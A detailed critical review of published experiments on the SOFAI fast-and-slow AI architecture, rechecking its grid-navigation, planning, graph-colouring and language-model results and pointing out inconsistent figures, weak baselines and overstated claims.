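In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues go further and write that SOFAI beats both solvers "in all the considered criteria (length, reward, and time)". Their table contains only the results for pRand = 0, where SOFAI beats both solvers only on reward. The slow solver makes shorter trips than SOFAI, and the fast solver takes less time. Two sentences later, they make the narrower, correct claim that SOFAI is better than the fast solver on reward and length, and better than the slow solver on reward and time. Khandelwal and colleagues had already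 made a similarly broad claim in December 2024, summarizing the 2022 grid results and the 2023 planning results together as an improvement over either kind of solver.

### Skill learning

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also tracked which solver made the moves over successive trips. With a completely random fast solver, SOFAI used the slow solver for most moves throughout, and even more after about 250 trips. With the other four versions, the fast solver's share grew over time, but it overtook the slow solver's share only when pRand was below 0.5. This happened after about 150 trips at pRand = 0 and almost immediately at pRand = 0.25.

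The gradual shift from the slow solver to the fast one, which the developers call skill learning, is therefore clearest at pRand = 0. At pRand = 0.25, where SOFAI performs best, the fast solver makes most of the moves almost from the start, so there is hardly any period when the slow solver makes most of them and the fast one learns from it.

The developers compare the handover with learning to read, but reading is a more general skill because it applies to texts a person has never seen. SOFAI's fast solver has learned which move to make in each cell to reach one particular goal. If the goal moved to the opposite corner, much of the solver's record would be misleading. The experiment shows that the system can store the slow solver's good decisions and reuse them in the same situation. This saves time, but storing results for reuse is a long-established programming technique.

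### Risk aversion

To test risk aversion, the developers compared the two extreme settings, using the fast solver with pRand = 0.25:

| | ra = 0 | ra = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per trip | 1.75 | 0.94 |
| Reward | −201 | −121 |
| Share of moves by the slow solver | 22% | 34% |

At maximum risk aversion, SOFAI broke about 47% fewer rules. The developers describe the result as "minimal constraint violation", although by their count the system still broke nearly one rule per trip. They did not report results for risk-aversion settings between 0 and 1, so it isn't clear whether violations fall steadily as risk aversion rises.

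The reward and standard deviation at ra = 1 match SOFAI's at pRand = 0.25 in the main comparison to two decimal places, so the main runs seem to have used maximum risk aversion. The developers do not mention this. At ra = 0, SOFAI's reward of −201 is only slightly better than the slow solver's −208, so most of its advantage in reward depends on the risk-aversion setting.

More use of the slow solver cannot be the whole reason for the improvement, because SOFAI at ra = 1 did much better than the slow solver alone while using it for only a third of the moves. The developers give no violation count for the slow solver in these runs, but its average reward and trip length imply about 3.4 violations per trip. The module may have called the slow solver at the right moments, or the fast solver may have learned to avoid the slow solver's worst mistakes. The published averages are not enough to distinguish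 these explanations.

The violation counts also don't match the rewards. At ra = 1, an average trip loses 38 points for its 9.4 moves and earns 10 for reaching the goal. The average net loss is 121 points, so about 94 must come from broken rules. At 50 points each, that is 1.9 violations, twice the reported 0.94. The rewards at ra = 0 also fit double the reported count, or 3.5 violations. If the program halved both counts, the relative improvement from higher risk aversion still holds, but the system broke nearly two rules per trip at its most cautious setting.

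### The ablation runs

An ablation study changes or removes part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues report one in an appendix. They varied the tolerance in the module's quick check and switched reflection on and off for all five fast solvers, in grids with three or four penalized directions, for a total of 60 combinations.

These runs are less favorable to SOFAI and don't support the claim that it beats both solvers. The slow solver alone earned a higher average reward in 59 of the 60 combinations, though SOFAI was faster in 56. For example, with four penalized directions, a tolerance of 0.95, reflection on and pRand = 0.25, SOFAI took 34 milliseconds and the slow solver took 101, but SOFAI lost 24% more points. Accepting somewhat worse results for the extra speed may be worthwhile when time is short.

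Risk aversion (ra) may explain part of the difference from the main results. The appendix does not give the value of ra used in the ablation. At ra = 1, every move goes on from the quick check to the next stage whatever the tolerance is, so changing the tolerance should have had no effect. It had a large effect in the ablation, so the developers probably used a lower value of ra, unless the program differs from the published rule on this point too.

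The module also adapted less to a bad fast solver. With four penalized directions, a tolerance of 0.95 and no reflection, the slow solver made 24% of the moves when the fast solver was completely random and 21% when pRand was 0.25, even though the fast solver was much better in the second case. With the random solver, SOFAI lost 1,064 points per trip, while the slow solver alone lost 158. SOFAI therefore seems to have needed high risk aversion to succeed with a random fast solver in the main runs.

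Reflection increased the average computation time per trip in all 30 pairs of runs, although the developers conclude that it brought "consistent improvements across all evaluation metrics". At pRand = 0, the increase was sometimes more than 60%. Reflection raised the average reward in 23 pairs and lowered it in 7. Five of those 7 were at pRand = 0, so reflection was mostly harmful with the version of the fast solver that *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* uses for its table.

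SOFAI seems to break fewer rules than the slow solver in some of these runs, but the violation counts again don't match the scores. In the 34-millisecond example, SOFAI has 1.6 violations per trip and the slow solver has 2.6. One fewer violation should add about 50 points to SOFAI's score and its two extra moves should subtract about 9, so it should score roughly 42 points higher than the slow solver, but it scored 38 points lower.

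The completely random solver's count also looks too low. With half the directions and 18 of 81 cells penalized (assuming the grid was still 9 by 9), it should break about 0.7 rules per move, or 55 in its average trip of 76 moves. Its reward implies 52, but the reported count is 27. The slow solver's count agrees well with its reward, so the appendix seems to give about half the true number for the fast solver and for SOFAI, but the full number for the slow solver. With its counts doubled, SOFAI clearly breaks fewer rules than the slow solver only at pRand = 0. In the grids with four penalized directions, its trips at that setting took 42 to 47 moves, compared with the slow solver's 10, and it lost more points on the extra moves than it saved by avoiding penalties.

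Chance may also explain some of the differences, in both the main results and the appendix. Most of the standard deviations are larger than the averages. In the main runs, for example, the slow solver's average reward is −208, with a standard deviation of 437. Even with this much variation between individual trips, an average over 5,000 trips could be precise if the trips were independent. But the trips are not independent, because they all take place in the same ten grids, and the fast solver's early experience in a grid affects all its later trips there.

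A few unlucky grids can change the averages considerably. If four of the eight directions are penalized at random, there is a 2 in 7 chance that they include all three directions leading toward one side of the grid. When the goal lies on that side, every route breaks a rule at each step toward it, unless the system slips. The chance is 1 in 14 with three penalized directions and zero with the two used in 2022. This may be why the slow solver's average loss in the appendix rises from 40 points with three penalized directions to 158 with four.

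The slow solver's average reward was −208 in the main runs and −158 in the appendix's runs with the same number of penalized directions. The solver doesn't learn between trips, so this 50-point difference presumably comes from a new set of grids or from chance. It is almost as large as SOFAI's 52-point lead over the slow solver at pRand = 0 in the main comparison. The developers published only averages across grids, so it is unclear whether SOFAI wins in most grids or owes its lead to one or two where the slow solver did badly.

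## Experiment two: planning

Plan-SOFAI, the second working version of SOFAI, solves planning problems. Its solvers produce a complete sequence of actions, which a program can test before anyone uses it. Fabiano and colleagues published the first results in March 2023, and *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* added results from more kinds of problems in 2025.

### Two kinds of planning problem

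In classical planning, the planner has a complete description of the starting situation, every action has a predictable effect, and nothing else changes the situation. A common test domain is Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges blocks and can hold only one at a time. *Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four blocks. Block 4 is on block 2, which is on block 3, and block 1 is alone on the table. The goal is a tower with blocks 4, 1, 2 and 3 from top to bottom. The plan has six actions: lift block 4, put it on the table, pick up block 1, put it on block 2, pick up block 4 and put it on block 1.

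In multi-agent epistemic planning, the goals can also concern what agents know or believe. The test domain is Coin in the Box. A coin lies in a locked box, one agent has the key, and nobody knows which side of the coin is up. Suppose Anna has the key, and Ben and Carla are in the room with her. The goal is that Anna knows which side is up, Ben knows that she knows, and Carla doesn't notice anything. Anna can distract Carla, open the box and peek inside while Ben watches. The planner has to track what each person believes, including what they believe about each other's beliefs, so the search takes much more computation. No program can determine for every such problem whether a plan exists.

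### The solvers

The slow solvers are existing planners. Fast Downward solves classical problems and EFP 2.0 solves epistemic ones. The 2025 experiment added LPG, a classical planner that uses local search to repair a flawed plan step by step. It is quick, but its plans are often longer than necessary.

One type of fast solver finds the previously solved problem most similar to the new one and returns that problem's plan unchanged, using the similarity as its confidence. Fabiano and colleagues tried two measures of similarity. Jaccard similarity is the share of facts that two problem descriptions have in common, and Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one description into the other.

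The other fast solver is Plansformer, a version of CodeT5, a language model originally trained on program code. Pallagani and colleagues trained it further on 14,400 problems in each of four domains, paired with the shortest plans Fast Downward had found. On new problems from the same domains, 84% of its plans were valid, and it took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 10 seconds for Fast Downward. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the pieces of text in its plan.

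Plansformer was trained on a narrow range of problems, with only two to five blocks in Blocksworld. On another Blocksworld collection with different object names, 66% of its plans were valid. A copy trained on one domain couldn't solve problems from another without further training. Plansformer can't handle epistemic problems because their descriptions exceed its input limit of 512 tokens (short pieces of text). It also doesn't learn while Plan-SOFAI is running, so it can't show the skill learning seen in the grid.

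### How the module judges a plan

The 2023 module has five parameters:

| Parameter | Default | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A (acceptable correctness) | 0.5 | The share of the goals that a plan must reach |
| T1 | 20 | Solved problems needed in the domain before the module considers the fast solver's confidence |
| T2 | 20 | Problems the fast solver must have solved before its past performance counts |
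| T3 (risk aversion) | 0.6 | The level that adjusted confidence must reach |
| ε | 0.1 | Scales the chance of trying the fast plan despite low confidence |

In the first phase, the module multiplies the fast solver's confidence by the average share of goals that its earlier plans reached. With a confidence of 0.8 and an average of 0.9, the result is 0.72, which is above T3. (The printed pseudocode adds up the shares but never divides by the number of plans, presumably by mistake.)

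A checker then simulates the plan's actions and calculates the share of goals that are true at the end. If this share is below A, the module calls the slow solver, however confident the fast solver was. This prevents a useless plan from being accepted because the fast solver was overconfident. The grid system had no such test for a proposed move.

If the adjusted confidence is too low, the module calculates the expected cost as in the grid, except that it bases the expected time on how long problems of similar difficulty usually take. If the cost is above 1, or with a 4% probability at the default settings, it tries the fast plan anyway, subject to the same check. Otherwise it calls the slow solver if the plan falls short of A, or if

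1 − expected cost × (1 − T3) > share of goals reached × average share for earlier plans

Suppose the expected cost is 0.5, so the left side is 0.8. If a plan reaches 75% of its goals and earlier plans averaged 0.9, the right side is 0.675 and the slow solver runs.

Under the same formula, a complete plan can still go to the slow solver. If the plan reaches every goal but the average for earlier plans is 0.7, the right side is only 0.7. The fast solver's record helps predict whether a plan will work, but by this point the checker has already tested the plan. A shorter plan might justify the extra search, but the formula doesn't include length.

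### The 2023 results

Fabiano and colleagues used 700 Blocksworld problems with 4 to 13 blocks and a 60-second limit, and 240 Coin in the Box problems with a 90-second limit. They counted a problem as solved if the plan reached at least half of its goals. As a baseline, they included a fast solver that retrieved a stored plan at random.

The last column below is not in their paper. It gives the largest number of complete plans that is consistent with their other figures.

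| Version | Solved | Average share of goals | Average time (s) | Complete plans, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocksworld (700 problems)** | | | | |
| Fast Downward alone | 586 | 0.84 | 12.3 | 586 |
| SOFAI, Jaccard retrieval | 593 | 0.79 | 11.6 | 520 |
| SOFAI, Plansformer | 671 | 0.89 | 18.7 | 582 |
| SOFAI, Plansformer and retrieval | 671 | 0.90 | 18.5 | 596 |
| SOFAI, random retrieval | 587 | 0.80 | 12.2 | 540 |
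| **Coin in the Box (240 problems)** | | | | |
| EFP 2.0 alone | 149 | 0.62 | 42.7 | 149 |
| SOFAI, Jaccard retrieval | 222 | 0.81 | 14.5 | 169 |
| SOFAI, Levenshtein retrieval | 207 | 0.89 | 19.6 | unclear |
| SOFAI, both retrieval measures | 197 | 0.67 | 20.0 | 127 |
| SOFAI, random retrieval | 181 | 0.66 | 27.8 | 138 |

Unsolved problems count as 0 in the average share, so the total comes entirely from the solved ones. With Plansformer, an average of 0.89 over 700 problems gives a total of about 623, which is 48 less than the 671 solved. Each accepted plan misses at most half of its goals, so at least 89 plans were incomplete, even allowing for rounding. That leaves at most 582 complete plans, fewer than Fast Downward found alone.

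In Blocksworld, then, SOFAI's gain consists almost entirely of partly correct plans. Only the version that combines Plansformer with retrieval could have produced more complete plans than Fast Downward, and by no more than ten. The epistemic results are better. Jaccard retrieval may have produced up to 20 more complete plans than EFP 2.0, in about a third of the time. (For Levenshtein retrieval, the printed average of 0.89 must be wrong, since 207 solved problems out of 240 allow 0.86 at most.)

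Fabiano and colleagues overstate the Blocksworld results. They report gains of 5% with Jaccard retrieval and 19% with Plansformer, but their counts give 1.2% and 14.5%. They also say their best version had the lowest average solving time, although it was about 50% slower than Fast Downward.

Random retrieval "solved" 32 more epistemic problems than EFP 2.0 did, so the threshold of half the goals is not demanding. One reason may be that goals can be true before the plan starts. Pallagani and colleagues' four-block example lists five goals: block 4 on block 1, block 1 on block 2, block 2 on block 3, block 3 on the table, and nothing on top of block 4. The last three are already true at the start, so a plan that did nothing would score 0.6 and pass.

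### What a partly correct plan is worth

If the slow solver runs out of time, the module returns the fast plan if that plan met the threshold A. Otherwise it returns nothing, an option the grid system lacks. Fabiano and colleagues argue that a plan that reaches some goals can be more useful than no plan. They add that some of their problems have no complete solution, and that an epistemic planner can't always detect this and may search until the time limit.

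The module can also settle for a partial plan when time isn't short. At the default setting, if the fast solver is confident enough, the module can accept a plan that reaches half of the goals and not start the slow solver.

The usefulness of a partial plan depends on the task. Delivering three parcels out of four is usually better than delivering none. But if Anna learns which side of the coin is up and Carla sees it too, the plan reaches one goal and makes another impossible, because Carla can't forget what she saw. The checker counts all goals equally, though Fabiano and colleagues mention that it could give some more weight. Users who need complete plans can set A to 1.

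### The 2025 results

The 2025 experiment set the threshold to 1, so the module skipped the cost-benefit comparison. The checker's result and the time estimate alone determined whether the slow solver started, and confidence no longer played a role.

The researchers generated 100 problems in each of six domains and gave every solver 60 seconds per problem. These are the averages across domains:

| Planner | Time (s) | Solved | Optimal |
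|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 2.21 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Fast Downward | 17.07 | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LPG | 0.66 | 100% | 45.5% |
| SOFAI, Plansformer and Fast Downward | 8.72 | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| SOFAI, Plansformer and LPG | 2.44 | 100% | 76.2% |

LPG alone solves every problem, in 0.66 seconds on average, so pairing it with Plansformer can't increase the number solved. The pair takes an extra 1.8 seconds but produces shorter plans in all six domains. For a robot that needs a minute per action, shorter plans would be well worth the delay. The delay might also be avoidable. Plansformer took about 2.2 seconds per problem here, compared with 0.06 in 2022, and at the earlier speed the pair would probably have been faster than LPG alone.

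Pairing Fast Downward with Plansformer helps in the two domains where Fast Downward often runs out of time. In Blocksworld, the share of problems solved rises from 51% to 83%. In Briefcaseworld, where the task is to move objects between places in a briefcase, the share rises from 6% to 23%, but Plansformer alone also solves 23%, so adding Fast Downward to it doesn't raise the share. In the other four domains, Fast Downward alone finds an optimal plan for every problem in about a tenth of a second or less, while the pair takes about 2 seconds and misses the optimal plan in a few cases.

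The Briefcaseworld results do show the effect of the module's time estimate. If Fast Downward had run to the time limit on all 77 problems that Plansformer failed to solve, the average time would have been about 49 seconds. The actual average was 27.7 seconds, so the module probably skipped Fast Downward on nearly half of those problems, apparently without losing any solutions.

The table doesn't support the article's claim that the LPG pair is the most effective system, both for the number of problems solved and for average optimality. The LPG pair ties with LPG alone on solved problems, and the Fast Downward pair has more optimal plans (81% against 76%). The meaning of "optimal" is also unclear. In Briefcaseworld, 23 of the LPG pair's plans count as optimal, but Fast Downward solved only 6 of the problems, so its plans can't have been the standard for all 23. Perhaps a plan counts as optimal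 if it is the shortest that any of the tested planners found.

Fast Downward's settings also matter. The researchers used a "blind" heuristic, which gives the search little guidance about how far it is from the goal. Fast Downward can handle much larger problems with a setup called LAMA, which looks for any valid plan, not necessarily the shortest. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) found that this setup solved 87 of 102 Blocksworld competition problems within 180 seconds, including some with plans of several hundred actions. Against that baseline, SOFAI's lead in solved Blocksworld problems would probably disappear, although its lead in optimal plans might not. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025), a group that includes IBM researchers, argue that work on planning with language models should adopt the planning community's established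 evaluation standards; using stronger baselines would be a good first step.

The 2025 article also leaves out a promising version of Plan-SOFAI. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Planning*, a 2024 teaching lab by Pallagani, Murugesan and colleagues, presented what seem to be the same runs without Briefcaseworld. The omitted version used both slow solvers, with Fast Downward planning from scratch and LPG completing partial plans. It solved 490 of the 500 problems in 2.2 seconds on average, with plans about 1% longer than optimal. The version with Fast Downward as its only slow solver solved 483 and took more than twice as long. Using a partly correct plan as a starting point seems better than discarding it, and safer than returning it as the answer.

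### Is this just generate-and-check planning?

With a threshold of 1, Plan-SOFAI looks a lot like the approach that Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues had already described in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and external checkers test it. If the plan fails, the model receives their criticism and tries again. In Blocksworld, this raised the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds. Any plan that passes is correct according to the checkers' model of the problem, even if the language model is unreliable.

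Plan-SOFAI differs from LLM-Modulo in two important ways. It gives Plansformer no feedback, so it makes less use of the checker. (SOFAI's developers added feedback in their next experiment, on graph colouring.) It also has a conventional planner to fall back on, whereas the basic LLM-Modulo loop can find a solution only if the language model eventually proposes one.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, SOFAI's developers reply that their system does more than plan and validate. They say it also splits problems into parts, rejects infeasible solutions early, refines the first plan with additional context, and switches strategies according to difficulty and available resources. The planning experiment clearly demonstrates only the last of these, when the system decides whether to start the slow solver. The architecture might allow all of them, but the tested system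 is close to generate-and-check with a fallback.

Kambhampati and colleagues raise a further objection, which also applies to their own framework, LLM-Modulo. If a conventional planner can solve a problem, using it directly can take orders of magnitude less computation. They justify LLM-Modulo mainly by problems that are hard to put in a form conventional planners accept, such as travel requests in ordinary language. All of Plan-SOFAI's test problems were already in such a form.

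### How well language models plan now

The best language models can now plan by themselves, though Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that they can't was reasonable in early 2024, when only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight competition domains, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, while the best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 none. When they replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231, so it wasn't relying mainly on familiar words.

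Smaller models are further behind. Göbel and colleagues let Claude Haiku 4.5 propose plans until one passed a check or 180 seconds had elapsed, and it solved 64% of their Blocksworld problems. Letting it try out actions one at a time in a simulator raised this only to 67% and used almost six times as many tokens per solved problem. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger size and written-out reasoning made models better at judging which actions are possible and what they change, but hardly better at working out which situations are reachable at all. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), where tasks require long sequences of software tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 77% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 52% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 3%.

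These results weaken the case for Plansformer as a component, since a general model can now plan in domains it wasn't specially trained for. But they strengthen the case for combining solvers. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems in one domain and Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but in another domain Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A system that ran both and kept any valid plan would have solved at least 279 of the 360 problems, many more than either solved alone.

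For such a pair, however, it would probably make more sense to reverse SOFAI's usual order, running the symbolic planner first and calling the language model only when the planner fails. The planner runs on a single processor core and often finishes within seconds, while the language model needs far more computing power and time.

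## Experiment three: graph colouring with a symbolic slow solver

SOFAI-v2 gives the fast solver feedback on the errors in its answer and runs it again, whereas the module in the planning experiment discarded any plan that failed its check. Khandelwal and colleagues tested SOFAI-v2 on graph colouring and presented it at the 2025 conference on Advances in Cognitive Systems.

### The problem

In a constraint satisfaction problem, a program has to choose a value for each of several variables without breaking any stated rule. Graph colouring is one such problem. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines called edges joining some of the pairs. Course notes from Aalto University treat each vertex as a variable and the k available colours as its possible values, with the rule that the two ends of each edge must have different colours. The notes use the problem to work out whether a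 computer program can run with only k hardware registers. Brélaz, in *New Methods to Color the Vertices of a Graph* (1979), gives the example of school timetables, where two lectures can't take place at the same time if they share a teacher or a class.

Suppose a school has five lectures, A to E, and the clashing pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A and A–C. Each colour stands for a time slot. The school needs at least three colours because A, B and C all clash with one another. Three are enough, since A can be red, B and D blue, and C and E green. SOFAI-v2 works on the decision version of the problem, in which the number of colours, k, is fixed in advance. The correct answer is either a valid colouring or a statement that none exists.

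### The check-and-retry loop

The fast solver is Mistral-7B, a small open language model released in 2023. It receives the graph as a list of edges and returns a colouring or "not solvable". The module scores a colouring by the share of edges whose ends have different colours, and accepts it only if the score is 1.

Suppose that, with three colours allowed, the model makes A and C red, B and D blue, and E green. Only the edge A–C breaks the rule, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. The module then fills in a template that names A and C as a conflicting pair. It can add a simpler example from part of the graph, such as a correct colouring of A, B and C alone. It can also add similar past cases from its episodic memory, a store of graphs the system has already handled. The model then tries again. If it changes C to green, the score rises to 1 and the module accepts the answer. If it changes A to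 green instead, A conflicts with E and the score stays at 0.83.

If the score hasn't improved after five rounds, or remains below a threshold, the module calls the slow solver. This is DSATUR with backtracking, a conventional search program. The next version of SOFAI used reasoning models instead. At each step, DSATUR colours the vertex whose neighbours have the largest number of different colours, since that vertex has the fewest options left. In the example, it would make A red, C blue and B green, then D red and E blue. With only two colours, it would find no colour for B, go back, try the remaining possibilities and conclude that the graph has no valid colouring.

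Naming the conflicts gives the model much more information than a bare rejection would. The score is less informative than it looks. If a program colours every vertex at random with k colours, each edge has a 1 − 1/k chance of being correct, so the expected score is 0.67 with three colours and 0.9 with ten. Nor does a high score mean a solution is near. The best two-colouring of the five lectures also scores 0.83, although no valid two-colouring exists. Past cases are also of limited use, because one extra edge can make a colouring invalid. If B and D also clashed, the solution above would be wrong.

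### The results

Khandelwal and colleagues tested graphs with 5 to 50 vertices, nominally 100 for each setting, and allowed 200 seconds per graph. One set contained only solvable graphs, one only unsolvable graphs, and one a half-and-half mixture. They ran each system three times on every graph, counted a success if any of the three runs succeeded, and reported the best of the three times. These are the success rates, in percent:

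| Vertices | Solvable: DSATUR | Solvable: SOFAI-v2 | Unsolvable: Mistral-7B | Unsolvable: DSATUR | Unsolvable: SOFAI-v2 | Mixed: DSATUR | Mixed: SOFAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 80 | 80 | 38 | 77 | 94 | 77 | 84 |
| 20 | 5 | 7 | 46 | 4 | 76 | 3 | 39 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 39 |
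| 40 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 28 |

On solvable graphs, SOFAI-v2 had almost no advantage over DSATUR. They differed only at 20 vertices, where SOFAI-v2 solved 7.3% and DSATUR 5%, a gap of about two graphs. Neither solved any with 30 or more vertices. Mistral-7B alone coloured 9% of the solvable graphs with 5 vertices and none of the larger ones. Khandelwal and colleagues report that repeated feedback improved the model's own success on solvable graphs too, but from 15 vertices up this added hardly anything to what DSATUR achieved.

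The gains are almost entirely on unsolvable graphs, and the mixed set shows a smaller gain because half of it is unsolvable. The two sets of results may come from the same graphs. At 30 vertices, Mistral-7B, the original version of SOFAI and SOFAI-v2 have success rates of 54.17%, 62.50% and 72.92% on the unsolvable set. These rates can't come from 100 graphs, but they fit 26, 30 and 35 successes out of 48. The mixed-set rates fit the same numbers of successes out of about 90. The counts match in the same way at 40 and 50 vertices, so the "unsolvable" figures are probably from the unsolvable half of the mixed set. If so, the mixed results don't independently confirm them.

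The headline claim that SOFAI-v2's success rate is 10.5% higher than the symbolic solver's is also hard to derive from these figures. SOFAI-v2's average lead across the seven graph sizes is 0.3 percentage points on solvable graphs, 38 on unsolvable ones and 19 on the mixed set.

### What counts as solving an unsolvable graph

The module can check a proposed colouring by looking at each edge once. It has no such check for the reply "not solvable", so it accepts that reply without proof. That reply is always right on the unsolvable set, whether or not the model has any basis for it.

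A program that answered "not solvable" for every graph would therefore score 100% on the unsolvable set, 0% on the solvable set and about 50% on the mixed set. It would beat SOFAI-v2 on the mixed set at every size from 20 vertices up.

The loop may also make this reply more likely. When a graph has no valid colouring, every colouring the model proposes fails, and the module prompts it again until the model returns "not solvable" or the module stops prompting and calls DSATUR. Each extra round gives the model another chance to return "not solvable". The same happens on a solvable graph that the model can't colour, but there the reply would be wrong. The success rates don't show how often this happened, because a wrong "not solvable" and a run that reached the time limit both count as failures. A school that gets a false "not solvable" may hire another teacher, when with no answer it could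 have kept looking for a timetable.

Counting the best of three runs makes the problem worse. If a model is right in 23% of independent runs, at least one of three will be right 54% of the time, which is SOFAI-v2's success rate on unsolvable graphs with 50 vertices. DSATUR gains little from this rule because it normally makes the same choices every time. Taking the best of several attempts is legitimate for colourings, since a checker can pick out the valid one, but a user who received one "not solvable" reply and two failed colourings would not know what to conclude.

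Results from the original SOFAI, which runs the fast solver without the feedback loop, give some idea of how much the figures vary. At 40 vertices it got 47% of the unsolvable graphs right, compared with 33% for Mistral-7B alone. DSATUR solved none at this size, so it can't account for the difference. SOFAI-v2 also got 47%, so the feedback added nothing there. At 50 vertices, however, the feedback raised the rate from 4% to 54%, far too much to be chance. If it helped the model recognize unsolvable graphs, the gain would probably be more consistent. It seems more likely that the wording or length of the prompt affects how readily the model calls a graph unsolvable, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

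Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge the missing proofs as a limitation. A partial remedy would be for the module to require evidence it can check. If the model could list k + 1 vertices all joined to one another, as A, B and C are in the timetable, that would prove k colours are not enough. But many unsolvable graphs contain no such group. San Segundo reports in *A new DSATUR-based algorithm for exact vertex coloring* that random graphs with 60 vertices and half of all possible edges needed 10.7 colours on average, while their largest group of mutually joined vertices had about 8 members. For most such graphs, proving that nine colours are too few requires a search. The safest rule would be to treat "not solvable" as a reason to call the slow solver, and to report the answer as unproved if that solver runs out of time.

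### Is this DSATUR a fair baseline?

DSATUR was a sensible choice of algorithm. Furini, Gabrel and Ternier (2015), in *An improved DSATUR-based Branch and Bound for the Vertex Coloring Problem*, describe it as better than other exact methods on random graphs. *A Customized SAT-based Solver for Graph Coloring* (2025) also supports using it on such graphs. It compared several current programs, including some that translate the colouring rules into logical formulas for a general-purpose SAT solver. The SAT-based programs did best on a standard collection of 137 graphs, many of them structured, but an improved version of DSATUR beat them at every density on 5,000 random graphs with 70 to 110 vertices.

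The version of DSATUR used in SOFAI's experiment performed far worse than DSATUR normally does. San Segundo tested a freely available implementation on 450 random graphs with 60 vertices, at nine densities from 10% to 90% of all possible edges. The program found the minimum number of colours for every graph and proved it was the minimum. On a desktop computer, it took an average of 0.6 seconds or less at each density, after a preliminary search of up to 5 seconds for a large group of mutually joined vertices. Finding the minimum is at least as hard as SOFAI's task, because it settles, for every k, whether the graph can be coloured with k colours. In SOFAI's experiment, DSATUR had 200 seconds for graphs with half as many vertices and solved none.

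Modern hardware does not explain the gap. On a 1970s mainframe, Brélaz's exact method needed at most 5.54 seconds on average for eight random graphs with 10 to 55 vertices and about half of the possible edges. *Optimality Clue for Graph Coloring Problem* (2018) used a modified DSATUR for a harder task, counting all the ways to colour a graph with the minimum number of colours. The modified version finished within 40 minutes for all but 210 of 2,031 random graphs with 60 to 140 vertices.

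One likely cause is a shortcut missing from the pseudocode for SOFAI-v2's slow solver. Colours are interchangeable, so it makes no difference whether the first vertex becomes red, blue or green. Standard DSATUR therefore tries only the colours already in use plus one new one, as shown in the pseudocode by Furini and colleagues. Without this restriction, the slow solver can try 6 equivalent arrangements for the three mutually clashing lectures with three colours, where standard DSATUR tries one. For ten mutually joined vertices and ten colours, the number is 3,628,800. The waste is most serious on unsolvable graphs, where the program has to rule out every possibility before it can stop. SOFAI-v2 gained most of its advantage on these graphs.

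The missing shortcut doesn't easily explain the failures on solvable graphs, though. DSATUR's first pass, before any backtracking, is already a good method. Brélaz compared it with the known minimum on 59 random graphs with up to 100 vertices. It used 31 extra colours in total, and each miss adds at least one, so it must have found the minimum for at least 28 graphs. A working program should therefore have coloured many of SOFAI's solvable graphs almost immediately. Solving none of the 30-vertex graphs in 200 seconds suggests a serious fault in the program or in how the experiment ran it.

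This also affects the speed result. Khandelwal and colleagues report that SOFAI-v2 was up to 30% faster than the symbolic solver, but the solver usually ran to the time limit, so SOFAI-v2 had little room to be slower. Unproved replies of "not solvable" probably saved some of that time too, since they end a run early.

SOFAI could have improved little on a standard version of DSATUR at these sizes. Standard DSATUR would have finished in about the time Mistral-7B needs to write out a single colouring, and it would have proved its negative answers. Running the fast solver first would only have added time, as it did for the easy planning problems. A fair test would need larger graphs, where SOFAI would have time to save. In San Segundo's tests, standard DSATUR's average time rose to as much as 30 seconds at 70 vertices and 153 seconds at 75. But the fast solver would also have to be much better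 than Mistral-7B, which couldn't colour any of the 10-vertex graphs on its own.

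## Experiment four: language models backed by reasoning models

SOFAI-LM keeps the check-and-retry loop from the graph-colouring experiment but replaces the symbolic slow solver with a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through steps before answering. The SOFAI-LM paper's title claims that a language model coupled with metacognition can outperform reasoning models.

### The system and its tasks

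The fast solver is Granite 3.3 8B with its thinking mode off or, in separate runs, Meta's Llama 3.1. The slow solver is DeepSeek R1 8B, Granite 3.3 8B with thinking on, or Qwen 3 8B, which appears as "Qwen 2.5 Pro" in the colouring results in the paper's supplement. These models are small, with about eight billion parameters each. DeepSeek's full R1 is more than 80 times as large.

The fast model now has up to 15 attempts at each problem. If they all fail, the reasoning model gets one attempt, and its answer is final.

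The first task is again graph colouring, on random graphs with 5 to 25 vertices, 100 of each size. Khandelwal and colleagues illustrate the loop with a graph of 10 vertices, 12 edges and four colours. The model's first answer gives vertices f, h, i and j the same colour, which breaks the rule on four edges. The module's printed feedback lists three (h–i, h–j and i–j) but omits f–i. It also includes a smaller solved problem, in which h, i and j have colours 1, 2 and 3. In one version of the example, the model's second answer uses exactly those three colours but gives the neighbours a and c the same colour, while in another version it is correct.

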